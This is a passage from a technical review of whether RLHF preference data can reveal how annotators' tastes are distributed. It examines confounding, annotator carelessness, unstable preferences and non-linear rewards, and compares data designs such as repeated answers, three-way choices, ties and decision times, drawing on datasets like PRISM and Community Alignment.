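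Otherwise, the limit on recovery is the finite number of responses. If responses could have any features, their midpoint hyperplanes would include every possible hyperplane, and the choice shares would determine the whole distribution of ideal points by the Cramér–Wold theorem. As responses are added, the number of unknown regions grows faster than the number of equations, as the table shows, but the regions also get smaller. If the responses eventually fill the space, populations that give the same answers can differ only in finer and finer detail. Tatli and colleagues leave open how much such populations can differ for a given set of responses.

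*PAL* (2024), which uses ideal points to train reward models for diverse users, treats the Bradley–Terry rule as an ideal-point model with noisy choices, whose probabilities follow a logistic curve. The common weight still makes the distribution unique if responses can vary freely, but recovering it requires undoing the smoothing caused by the noise, with the same exponential growth in errors.

The developer also has to know how to measure distance. If caution matters twice as much as the chosen scale implies, the hyperplanes are in the wrong places. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) proves that, for typical sets of responses with d features, d or fewer comparisons per person provide no information about the right measure, however many people take part. The proof allows people's ideal points to depend on which pairs they saw. Assigning pairs at random rules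 that out, so the pooled shares from many different pairs could still show how much each feature matters. Five shoes or four answers about a necklace are unlikely to provide enough pairs.

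## Whether real annotation data meet the assumptions

Some of the conditions for recovering f concern who answers, which pairs they see and what the developer records, so they can fail during data collection. Others concern how people answer, and studies of annotators give some evidence on those.

### What the public datasets record

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, an older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

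| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Does the release link answers to annotators? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

A "comparison" in PRISM is a conversation turn in which the participant scores two to four responses on a slider. In Community Alignment, it is a choice of one response from four, which carries more information than a choice between two.

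HH-RLHF has about 1,470 comparisons per annotator on average, far more than the other two. That might be enough to estimate each person's weights on a few features, but the release doesn't show who gave which answer. The dataset also covers only 115 people. If 10% of a population dislike length, the share in a random group of 115 will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and more answers from the same people won't reduce that error. Specialist platforms also have few annotators. *SciArena* (2025), which compares models on questions about the scientific literature, reports 20,832 votes and an initial phase with 102 researchers.

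Some developers now release individual labels. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the HelpSteer2 dataset at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the separate annotations. Separate annotations alone don't link one annotator's answers across prompts.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that usually at most one person labels each comparison. An analyst therefore has to estimate P(x) by pooling different pairs with similar feature differences, so it matters who judged those pairs and whether the features are the right ones.

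### Who chooses the prompts

The model assumes that people's tastes are independent of the pairs they judge, and assigning prompts at random ensures this. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60.

Many platforms let people write their own prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes Arena, a public website for comparing language models, where users submit a prompt, see responses from two randomly assigned models, and can then choose whether to vote. Because the models are assigned at random, the pair of responses doesn't depend on the user's tastes once the prompt is fixed. But those tastes may affect both the prompt and the decision to vote.

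*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as confounding, which arises in medicine when sicker patients choose a different treatment. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do.

Confounding can lead an analyst to infer groups of annotators who don't exist. Suppose half of users have a length weight of 0.5 (per hundred words) and half have −0.5. If prompts were randomly assigned, the longer response would win 50% of the time, whatever the difference in length. But suppose users write their own prompts, and those who like length write 65% of the prompts whose responses differ by 400 words and 35% of those whose responses differ by 100 words. The longer response then wins 61% of comparisons at the larger difference and 46% at the smaller one. An analyst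 who assumes that users' length weights are independent of the difference in length could fit both figures exactly with a population in which 56% mildly like length, 24% detest it and the rest don't care, even though no user dislikes length that strongly.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much confounding affects prediction, using a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair has one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They trained reward models that received the user's objective as an input, and varied how often users who cared about harmlessness judged the prompts designed to provoke harm. When objective and prompt type always matched, as in the original dataset, accuracy on mismatched examples fell below 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts more evenly.

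In PRISM, what people ask depends moderately on who they are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, sorted participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region predicted the topic. 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would give 1%. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. The assumption is about tastes, though, and demographics are only a proxy for them.

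PRISM's later turns break the assumption more directly. After the opening turn, both responses come from the model the participant has just rated highest, so a person who likes cautious answers will tend to see pairs from a cautious model. An analyst can avoid this by using only the opening turns, but that leaves 8,011 of the 27,172 turns.

### How widely the comparisons vary

Each prompt has only a few responses, but a feature such as length takes many values across thousands of prompts. Pooling prompts can therefore provide the nearly continuous variation that the theorems require, as long as each annotator gives length the same weight for every prompt.

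The range of length gaps is a bigger problem. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to stop length from dominating people's judgments, so large gaps should be rare. In the earlier example, distinguishing one broad group of annotators from two narrower ones at a 50-word gap took over 500 million comparisons.

Learned features fail for a different reason. Liu and colleagues list representations that range from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. With 4,096 features, f has about 8.4 million second moments, which is already 36 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. Some directions in the representation also never vary within a pair. For example, a number that records only the topic of the prompt is the same for both responses, so no comparison can reveal anyone's weight on it.

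Even named features tend to be correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between the scores for truthfulness and for following instructions in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They simulated choices from a known reward based on these two scores, and tested reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have shown the problem.

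Sometimes the responses do not differ in the relevant way at all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values expressed in them. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

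They then had the judge relabel PRISM as if every annotator held one chosen value, and fine-tuned models on the result. The tuned models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. Models tuned on candidate responses from the diverse-values prompt did so about 70–90% of the time. The labels followed a single known preference in both cases, so the failure on PRISM came from the lack of contrast between its responses.

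Filtering can narrow the range further. The web-development dataset in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) excludes all ties and all pairs whose outputs differ by less than 5% of their characters. Dropping similar pairs removes some of the small differences that several uniqueness results rely on, but doesn't change P(x) for the pairs that remain.

Dropping ties does change it, because whether a vote is dropped depends on the annotator's answer. In the population where 20% of annotators have weights b and 80% don't care, the indifferent ones might always declare a tie. The longer response in the necklace pair would then win 82% of the remaining votes instead of 56%, and the analyst would conclude that everyone likes length. Ties are common enough for this to matter. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day public contest between models, 288 of the 1,291 votes that passed the quality checks were ties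 or verdicts that both answers were bad.

### Is there anything that everyone likes?

Annotators' preferences about political and moral tone are unlikely to have the shared sign that the half-space condition requires. In the five-country survey, participants chose among responses written to express opposite poles of a value, a balanced response and a default one. In every country, a substantial share of participants fell on each side of both value dimensions studied (secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus security).

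Preferences about agreeing with the user don't appear to meet the assumptions any better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 pairs from the English part of Community Alignment. The chosen response was more agreeable in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest. People may disagree about agreeableness or not care about it, but this near balance doesn't support a strong preference shared by all.

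Whether annotators prefer a refusal depends on the request. Refusals lowered scores in PRISM on average, but an annotator checking for harmlessness will want one when the prompt asks for something dangerous, and two such annotators may disagree about which prompts warrant it. The PRISM estimates are already evidence against length.

There is more support for assuming that annotators value accuracy similarly. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had means of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16, while reflecting the participant's own values had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. However, Kirk and colleagues found that these stated opinions correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices.

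Relevance may be the best candidate for the shared feature. *RSI Arena* included test pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 261 of 269 of these across its two stages. However, an analyst would need pairs in which relevance varies by degrees, and ordinary datasets contain few clearly irrelevant answers. The 8 failures (3%) could also come from either a handful of people with odd tastes or a somewhat larger number of careless clicks.

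### Carelessness looks like weak preference

Let s be the size of an annotator's random shocks compared with the standard logistic. They choose the first response with probability

σ(x'β/s),

so their answers depend only on the ratio β/s. An annotator with weights (1, −2) and s = 2 answers exactly like one with weights (0.5, −1) and s = 1. Both pick the longer necklace response 82% of the time, and no set of choices, however large, can show which of them cares more. What the data can reveal is at best the distribution of β/s.

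Dividing each annotator's weights by s preserves a shared sign, because s is positive. It doesn't preserve a common weight. If everyone values accuracy equally but some people are more careful than others, their effective weights γ/s differ. It doesn't preserve independence either. Suppose tastes for length and caution are unrelated, but half of annotators have s = 1 and half have s = 3. The careless annotators then have smaller effective weights on both features, so the two effective weights are no longer independent.

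Random clicking is a different kind of carelessness. Suppose everyone has weights b but clicks at random half of the time. Then

P(x) = ½σ(x'b) + ½ × ½ = 0.25 + 0.5σ(x'b).

Exactly the same function also arises if half of annotators have weights b and half are indifferent, or if 75% have weights b and 25% have weights −b. An analyst with only one anonymous answer from each annotator could therefore report that a quarter of people hold the opposite taste when in fact all of them share the same taste and are not paying much attention.

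Attention checks limit this error but don't remove it. If careless voters in *RSI Arena* picked at random between the two answers, they would pass half of the checks, so a failure rate of 3% would mean that about 6% of votes were careless. An off-topic answer is also easy to spot, so a person who catches it may still skim two competent responses of 400 words each.

The noise depends on the interface as well as on the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game whose scoring rules the researchers knew. Training participants to judge routes by a particular formula brought their choices close to that formula. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only in some cases. When participants had to apply their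 training in a new game, the effect of training vanished for one of the formulas, possibly because of fatigue. A noise curve measured under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another, and results from these games are weak evidence about which curve fits judgments of text.

### Do annotators have stable preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who gave different scores to nearly the same material in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They used a language model's embeddings to find similar prompts, and counted two scores by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The paper also gives a rate of 56% for the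 median PRISM annotator, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few consistent people supplied most of the cases.

The PluriHarms cases came from seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of the ratings on those differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, and 8% of ratings put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

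Ghafouri and colleagues picked out 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave different scores to the same model's identical responses to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The cases are examples of instability, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

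All of these figures come from ratings, and comparisons may be more consistent. A participant who uses the top of the slider one day and the middle the next will give inconsistent scores but might still rank two responses the same way. The four PluriHarms pairs with a clear order are the closest these data come to comparisons, and they produced the fewest large errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

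Their other finding is a bigger problem for estimating f. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If consistency is related to taste, an analyst can't treat carelessness as noise independent of taste, and discarding careless annotators removes some opinions more than others. Part of the correlation could be an artefact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

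Unstable tastes don't necessarily prevent recovery of f, but they change its meaning. Suppose every annotator wants a long answer on 60% of occasions and a short one on 40%. With only one comparison from each annotator, the data would look the same as if 60% of annotators always wanted long answers and 40% always wanted short ones. A developer could serve everyone with fixed tastes by learning each user's preference once, but would have to ask users with unstable tastes every time.

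### When rewards aren't linear

Most of the results so far assume that reward rises in proportion to each feature. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) notes that many researchers make this assumption, and proves that a false one can distort the learned preferences, the ranking of items and the apparent importance of different criteria. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example in which people have an ideal length, as in the ideal-point model, but that length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

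A developer who fits a pooled Bradley–Terry model anyway still gets an answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove which one. With unlimited data, the fit minimises the average of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

where p is the true share choosing the first response in a pair and q is the share the model predicts. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The average counts each pair in proportion to how often annotators compared it. If some Bradley–Terry model in the fitted family matches all the true shares, the fit finds it. Otherwise the result is a compromise that favours the most frequent pairs.

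To see how much this matters, suppose all annotators agree that 300 words is ideal, and that responses of 100 and 500 words are each worth 2 less. The 300-word response beats either of them 88% of the time. Now fit a model with a single weight on length:

| Share of comparisons between 100 and 300 words | Share between 300 and 500 words | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.49 |
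| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.49 |

The annotators have the same tastes in every row. In the middle row the longer response wins half of the comparisons, so an analyst who assumes linear rewards would conclude that people are indifferent to length or evenly divided about it, even though they agree completely. The analyst could detect the error in this case, because the responses differ by 200 words in both kinds of pair, but the longer one wins 88% of the time in one kind and 12% in the other. Under linear rewards those shares would be equal. Adding squared length as a feature would fix the model.

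A more flexible reward model doesn't fix errors that come from disagreement between annotators. Xiao and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry can't represent a cycle, in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Three equal groups of annotators can produce this cycle even if each annotator is consistent. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the pooled fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, although most people prefer C to A and B to C.

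Pukdee and colleagues also show that the choice of pairs affects how much data the fit needs. For linear rewards, their error bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. This eigenvalue is close to zero when two features nearly always move together, as truthfulness and following instructions tend to do.

### A verdict on each condition

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason or exception |
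|---|---|---|
| Tastes are independent of the pairs people judge | Can be arranged | Requires randomly assigned prompts; doubtful where users write their own |
| Feature differences vary widely enough | Can be arranged for a few named features | Usually fails for learned embeddings, and for values that models rarely express |
| Everyone values some feature in the same direction | Usually fails | Relevance, and perhaps accuracy, are plausible exceptions |
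| Some feature has the same weight for everyone | Usually fails | Differences in care are enough to break it |
| Weights are independent of one another | Usually fails | Differences in care link all of a person's weights |
| The noise curve is known | Usually fails | Care varies between people, and instructions change how they choose |
| Preferences are stable | Usually met for clear differences in quality | Doubtful for value judgments and for trivial exchanges |
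| Rewards are linear in the features | Usually fails over wide ranges | Can be arranged over narrow ranges, or with added features such as squared length |
| The dataset links each person's answers | Can be arranged | PRISM and Community Alignment do it, and HH-RLHF doesn't |

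## Data that restore what single answers lose

PRISM and Community Alignment link each annotator's answers, which provides information that single answers lack. A third response, a tie button or a record of how long people took to answer can also provide it. The three populations discussed earlier answer single comparisons identically: one is split 60–40 between b = (0.5, −1) and −b, one has independent tastes, and in one 80% of annotators are indifferent. Each population judges a pair in which the first response is 150 words longer and 0.75 units less cautious, so x'b = 1.5.

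| What the developer records | 60–40 population | Independent population | Mostly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pick the first response | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Share who pick it both times when asked twice | 41.4% | 36.6% | 33.4% |
| Share who pick it from three responses, when the other two have equal features | 45.5% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| Share who declare a tie | 20.8% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
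| Average decision time, compared with an indifferent annotator's | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The figures for ties and decision times depend on models explained below. A single choice depends on an odd function of β, so annotators with opposite values b and −b cancel out. The other four measurements all involve an even function of β, so these annotators contribute equally.

### Asking the same person twice

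Suppose one annotator judges two pairs, with feature differences x and y. The chance that they pick the first response in both is

P₂(x, y) = E[σ(x'β)σ(y'β)] = ½P(x) + ½P(y) − ¼ + ¼E[tanh(x'β/2) tanh(y'β/2)].

Replacing β by −β changes the sign of both tanh terms, so their product stays the same. Single answers already give P(x) and P(y), and the second answer adds an average that depends only on the even part of f.

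Suppose half the annotators have preferences b and half have −b, and a pair has x'b = 1. An annotator asked about this pair twice picks the first response both times with probability 0.303, compared with 0.25 if everyone were indifferent. Overall, 61% of annotators repeat their answer, compared with 50% under indifference. With about 90 annotators, that difference is twice its sampling error.

Asking each annotator about two different pairs can show how tastes for different features are linked. Suppose half of annotators have weights (1, 1) on length and caution and half have (−1, −1). Each annotator judges one pair that differs by one unit of length and another that differs by one unit of caution. About 30% pick both the longer response and the more cautious one. If the weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead, only about 20% do.

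For small feature differences, the mixed derivative gives the second moments directly:

∂²P₂/∂x∂y' at zero = E[ββ']/16,

because the logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero. Higher derivatives give the rest. Every even number from 2 upwards is the sum of two odd numbers, and the odd-order derivatives of the logistic function at zero are never zero. Differentiating an odd number of times in x and an odd number of times in y therefore gives every even moment, and single answers give the odd ones. If f satisfies the Carleman condition and features vary in every direction around zero, two linked answers per annotator determine all of f. This is a derivation from the moment argument of Bajari and colleagues, not a published theorem. It doesn't need a shared sign or independent weights.

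### Is any finite number of binary answers enough?

The derivation conflicts with the abstract of the 2026 published version of the EM-DPO paper, where Chidambaram and colleagues say that binary comparisons can't identify preferences when infinitely many users each supply a finite amount of data. Their proof is the 50–50 example from earlier, which covers only one answer from each user. A second answer separates the two populations, so the claim is wrong for linear rewards with logistic noise.

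Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied comparisons from one person determine that person's β, and they warn that more features require more comparisons. However, their formula uses the person's exact choice probability on each pair, which a single answer doesn't reveal.

The claim is closer to the truth when no features connect one response to another. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank AI models by average reward when each user can value each model differently on every task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the logistic function turns reward differences, multiplied by a number s, into probabilities. The same user compares the same two models on the same task d times.

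If p is a user's chance of picking the first model, d answers from each user determine only the population averages of p, p², …, pᵈ. The average reward gap is the average of log(p/(1 − p))/s, which isn't a polynomial in p. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that match on the first d averages but rank the models in opposite orders. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows like log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest gap in average reward for which the ranking must be correct.

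Repeats help much more when preferences are weak relative to the noise. In the proof, each extra repeat multiplies the error that no method can avoid by about tanh(s/4), which is 0.24 for s = 1 and 0.85 for s = 5. Reducing that error tenfold therefore takes about two more repeats when s = 1 and 14 when s = 5.

One of their methods uses the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k.

Here pᵏ is the chance that the first model wins k times in a row, so the method can estimate each term from whether a user's first k answers all favour that model. It draws a random stopping point for each user and gives later terms more weight because it reaches them less often. The average number of repeats then stays bounded however small ε is, although some users must answer more often. In simulations where the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002, the average never exceeded 2.24. A simpler method estimates each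 user's reward gap, clips it to the allowed range and averages the results. Clipping biases these estimates, so the number of repeats needed grows like 1/ε².

Aiyer and Shao also ran simulations with rewards fitted to votes from Arena, but no real user answered the same question repeatedly. Asking users to do this would be a big change. Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, on prompts they chose themselves.

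Linear rewards reduce the requirement to two answers because changing x supplies information that would otherwise take more repeats.

### Separating lasting disagreement from noise

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies one pair at a time, without assuming features or a logistic curve. It codes a preference for the first response as +1, a preference for the second as −1 and no preference as 0. Annotators who have no preference but must choose do so at random. Three numbers describe a pair:

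- μ is the average code across annotators and occasions.
- τ is the variance between annotators' own averages, so it measures lasting disagreement.
- α is how often annotators have no preference.

Single forced choices determine μ but not α or τ, which can take any non-negative values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if a pair splits 70–30, then μ = 0.4, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.6 and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α.

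If annotators answer the same comparison twice, τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are an annotator's two answers, coded +1 or −1. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ. In the 50–50 population with x'b = 1, those rates are 50% and 39%, so τ is about 0.21. In the logit model, τ is the variance of tanh(x'β/2) across annotators. Measuring τ for many values of x therefore gives information about the even part of f, even if no annotator compares more than one pair.

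This calculation assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent once we know their tastes, which is false if annotators remember their first answer. Suppose everyone is indifferent and answers at random, except that half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 25% of annotators then give two different answers, and the formula gives τ = 0.5, more than twice the value for the population with two real camps. A passing mood that influences both answers has a similar effect. Developers can reduce these problems by leaving time between the questions and using different pairs with similar feature differences.

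Saravanan and colleagues also simulated a developer who must decide whether to average out disagreement on a pair, personalise the response or ask users for more information. With only anonymous forced choices, the developer was close to guessing. Repeats helped identify the pairs that called for personalisation, and a no-preference option identified those that called for more information. The simulated annotators satisfied all the theory's assumptions, so the simulation tests the method but isn't evidence about real people.

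### Grouping annotators by all their answers

EM-DPO can use linked answers without estimating any annotator's β. It applies the EM steps described earlier to several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of annotator. It infers each annotator's type from the product of the probabilities of all their answers, and retrains each copy by DPO instead of refitting a logistic regression.

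Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed national polls. Each user answered 32 questions. Compared with a single model trained on everyone, the best-matching copy was more accurate for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%).

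A further step combined the copies into one model, chosen to limit the largest loss that any group suffers from not having its own model. The combined model's largest loss was 1.73 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.18 for the single model. The method helped the worst-served group, but grouping users didn't consistently improve predictions.

### Offering a third response

Annotators can reveal the even part in one answer if they choose from three responses. Suppose two responses have the same features and the third differs from them by x. Under the logit model, the share choosing the third is

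E[e^(x'β)/(2 + e^(x'β))] = E[σ(x'β − log 2)].

The −log 2 appears because the response is compared with two others instead of one. Like the shared bias towards the first response discussed earlier, it stops opposite tastes from cancelling. The second derivatives at x = 0 are (2/27)E[β_jβ_k], whereas with two responses they are zero.

In the 50–50 population with x'b = 1, the share choosing the odd one out is 0.366, compared with 0.333 under indifference. It takes about 850 answers to make that difference twice its sampling error. Doubling the feature gap raises the share to 0.425 and cuts the number of answers needed to about 105. Linked answers are more efficient in this example, since 90 annotators answering twice are enough at the smaller gap and about 12 at the larger one.

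Bajari and colleagues' theorem for three or more options does not require independent weights, as their two-option result does. The choice probabilities determine f if the random shocks are independent Gumbel draws, β is independent of the features people see, f satisfies the Carleman condition, and features vary continuously in some region around the point where all options have equal features.

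The moment argument requires that no derivative of e^a/(J + e^a) is zero at a = 0, where J is the number of rivals. The fourth derivative, for example, is proportional to J⁴ − 11J³ + 11J² − J. After division by J, the first and last coefficients are 1 and −1, so the only whole numbers that could make it zero are 1 and −1. The same holds for the other derivatives, so none of them is zero when there are two or more rivals.

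The Gumbel assumption can fail when two of the three responses are near-copies, because annotators may treat them as one option. An indifferent population would then choose the other response half the time instead of a third of the time, and an analyst using the formula above would mistake this for strong disagreement. The two similar responses should therefore have the same measured features but be different texts.

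If the theorem's conditions hold, it applies to Community Alignment's four-way choices. But developers often break such choices into pairs, recording the chosen response as having beaten each of the others. In the 50–50 example with three responses, the odd one out would then beat each rival in 53.6% of the recorded pairs, even though annotators comparing the two directly would split evenly. Annotators would appear to like length on average if the odd one out is the longest response, and to dislike it if it is the shortest. Fitting the original choices avoids this error.

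### Tests of three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices using simulated people of three personality types. Each person chose once, picking the phrase that best suited them from a list. Their reward depended on the phrase's scores on five personality traits, which each type weighted differently. Two types, each making up 30% of people, had opposite weights, (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) and (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5). The remaining 40% had weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each type.

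| Method | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary clustering, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary clustering, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

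Adding a third option improved EM-DPO for both opposed types, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO still did far worse than the models trained with known types. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three phrases, since ordinary clustering also improved. The single model did well only on the third type, probably because the preferences of the other two cancelled out.

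Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result for a different model, the correlated probit, which assumes that people's utilities for the items follow a joint normal distribution. If every item has the same average utility, each pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. But if A and B are nearly identical and C is different, C wins half of the three-way choices and A and B a quarter each, whereas three unrelated items would each win a third. They prove that pairwise choices never determine the correlations, but that adding three-way choices determines both the averages and the correlations, up to changes that leave everyone's choices the same.

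The normal shape leaves only averages and correlations to estimate, so the number of answers needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε², the usual rate for a poll. The guaranteed sample size also scales with γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. Halving γ multiplies that size by about 17 million, so the theorem offers little practical guidance when some rankings are rare.

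In tests on real ratings of sushi, jokes and films, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two others the person preferred. The correlated model trained on three-way choices did better than the same model trained on pairs in all 16 settings, by up to five percentage points. But it was more accurate than an ordinary logit, which ignores correlations, in only one of the 16. That setting used a sushi dataset in which everyone had ranked every item, and the model scored 68% against the logit's 66%. They attribute the modest gains to large differences in average popularity, which the logit already captures.

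Correlations mattered more in choosing a menu. Under the logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. Under the correlated model, it was tuna and sea urchin, which is divisive but popular with people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on the second menu. A developer choosing two styles of response to offer users faces the same problem, so predictive accuracy alone would understate the value of knowing f.

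### Ties and strength of preference

A tie button can reveal disagreement if people press it when they have little preference. In a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, an annotator declares a tie unless one response is ahead by more than some margin k, after random error. The probabilities of choosing the first and second responses are then

σ(x'β − k) and σ(−x'β − k),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The tie probability is an even function of β, since it is the same for annotators with opposite weights.

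If k = log 2, indifferent annotators declare a tie a third of the time, while the 50–50 population with x'b = 1 does so 26.9% of the time. With about 210 answers, this difference is twice its sampling error. The developer can estimate k from pairs of responses with equal features, because the share of ties in those pairs is tanh(k/2) whatever the distribution of tastes.

The model assumes that everyone uses the same margin for declaring a tie. If some annotators avoid the tie button out of habit, a low share of ties could reflect that habit rather than strong preferences. Saravanan and colleagues make no assumption about when people declare ties, and prove that one can then recover α and μ from ties, but not τ. If a pair splits 50–50 without any ties, the annotators might have firm, opposing preferences, or they might be choosing at random and never pressing the tie button.

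Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can also help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If people use the stronger label when the reward difference is larger, it will be more common in the divided population. MultiPref records preference strength, so analysts could test this on existing data.

However, finer labels don't help with every task. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that counting wins can rank items more accurately than averaging scores for how strongly each item won. As the number of answers grows, the error probability from counting wins becomes negligible compared with that from averaging scores. Suppose "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2, and annotators use them equally often. For two closely matched items, averaging scores takes about 11% more answers than counting wins to reach the same accuracy.

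This result depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the gap between two items affects which one wins but not how strongly the annotator says they prefer it. The strength label is then pure noise, and discarding it can only help. Xu and colleagues also assume that everyone shares one true ranking, so there is no distribution of tastes to recover. A developer should check whether strong labels become more common as feature gaps widen. If they do, discarding the strength labels loses information about f.

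### Timing the answer

Response times are cheap to record and don't require anyone's identity. Echenique and colleagues use the drift–diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one response or the other accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary at B or −B. The drift v is the average speed at which evidence accumulates towards the first response, and it is proportional to the annotator's reward difference. The chance of choosing the first response is σ(2Bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry rule. The average decision time is

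B tanh(Bv)/v,

or B² when v = 0. People with strong preferences decide faster, whichever response they prefer.

In the earlier example, response 2 won 56% of comparisons despite offending 10% of users. The drift–diffusion model implies that the offended users decide about five times as fast as the others, so their decision times show how strongly they feel.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t. They multiply the weight by +1 if the annotator chose the first response and by −1 if the annotator chose the second. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the average drift. The method works with one anonymous answer per person and doesn't need the tiny feature differences that choices alone require. It also eliminates the guaranteed loss that Gölz and colleagues calculated for choice data. The weights depend on B, which the method estimates mainly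 from the fastest answers, because preferences have little effect on how soon those occur.

A test on real data used 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and $10 later. Each person's weights were first estimated separately and averaged, and the direction of that average was then estimated from anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the estimate that used timing was about 4 degrees off, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. Both were close, so the advantage of using timing was consistent but small.

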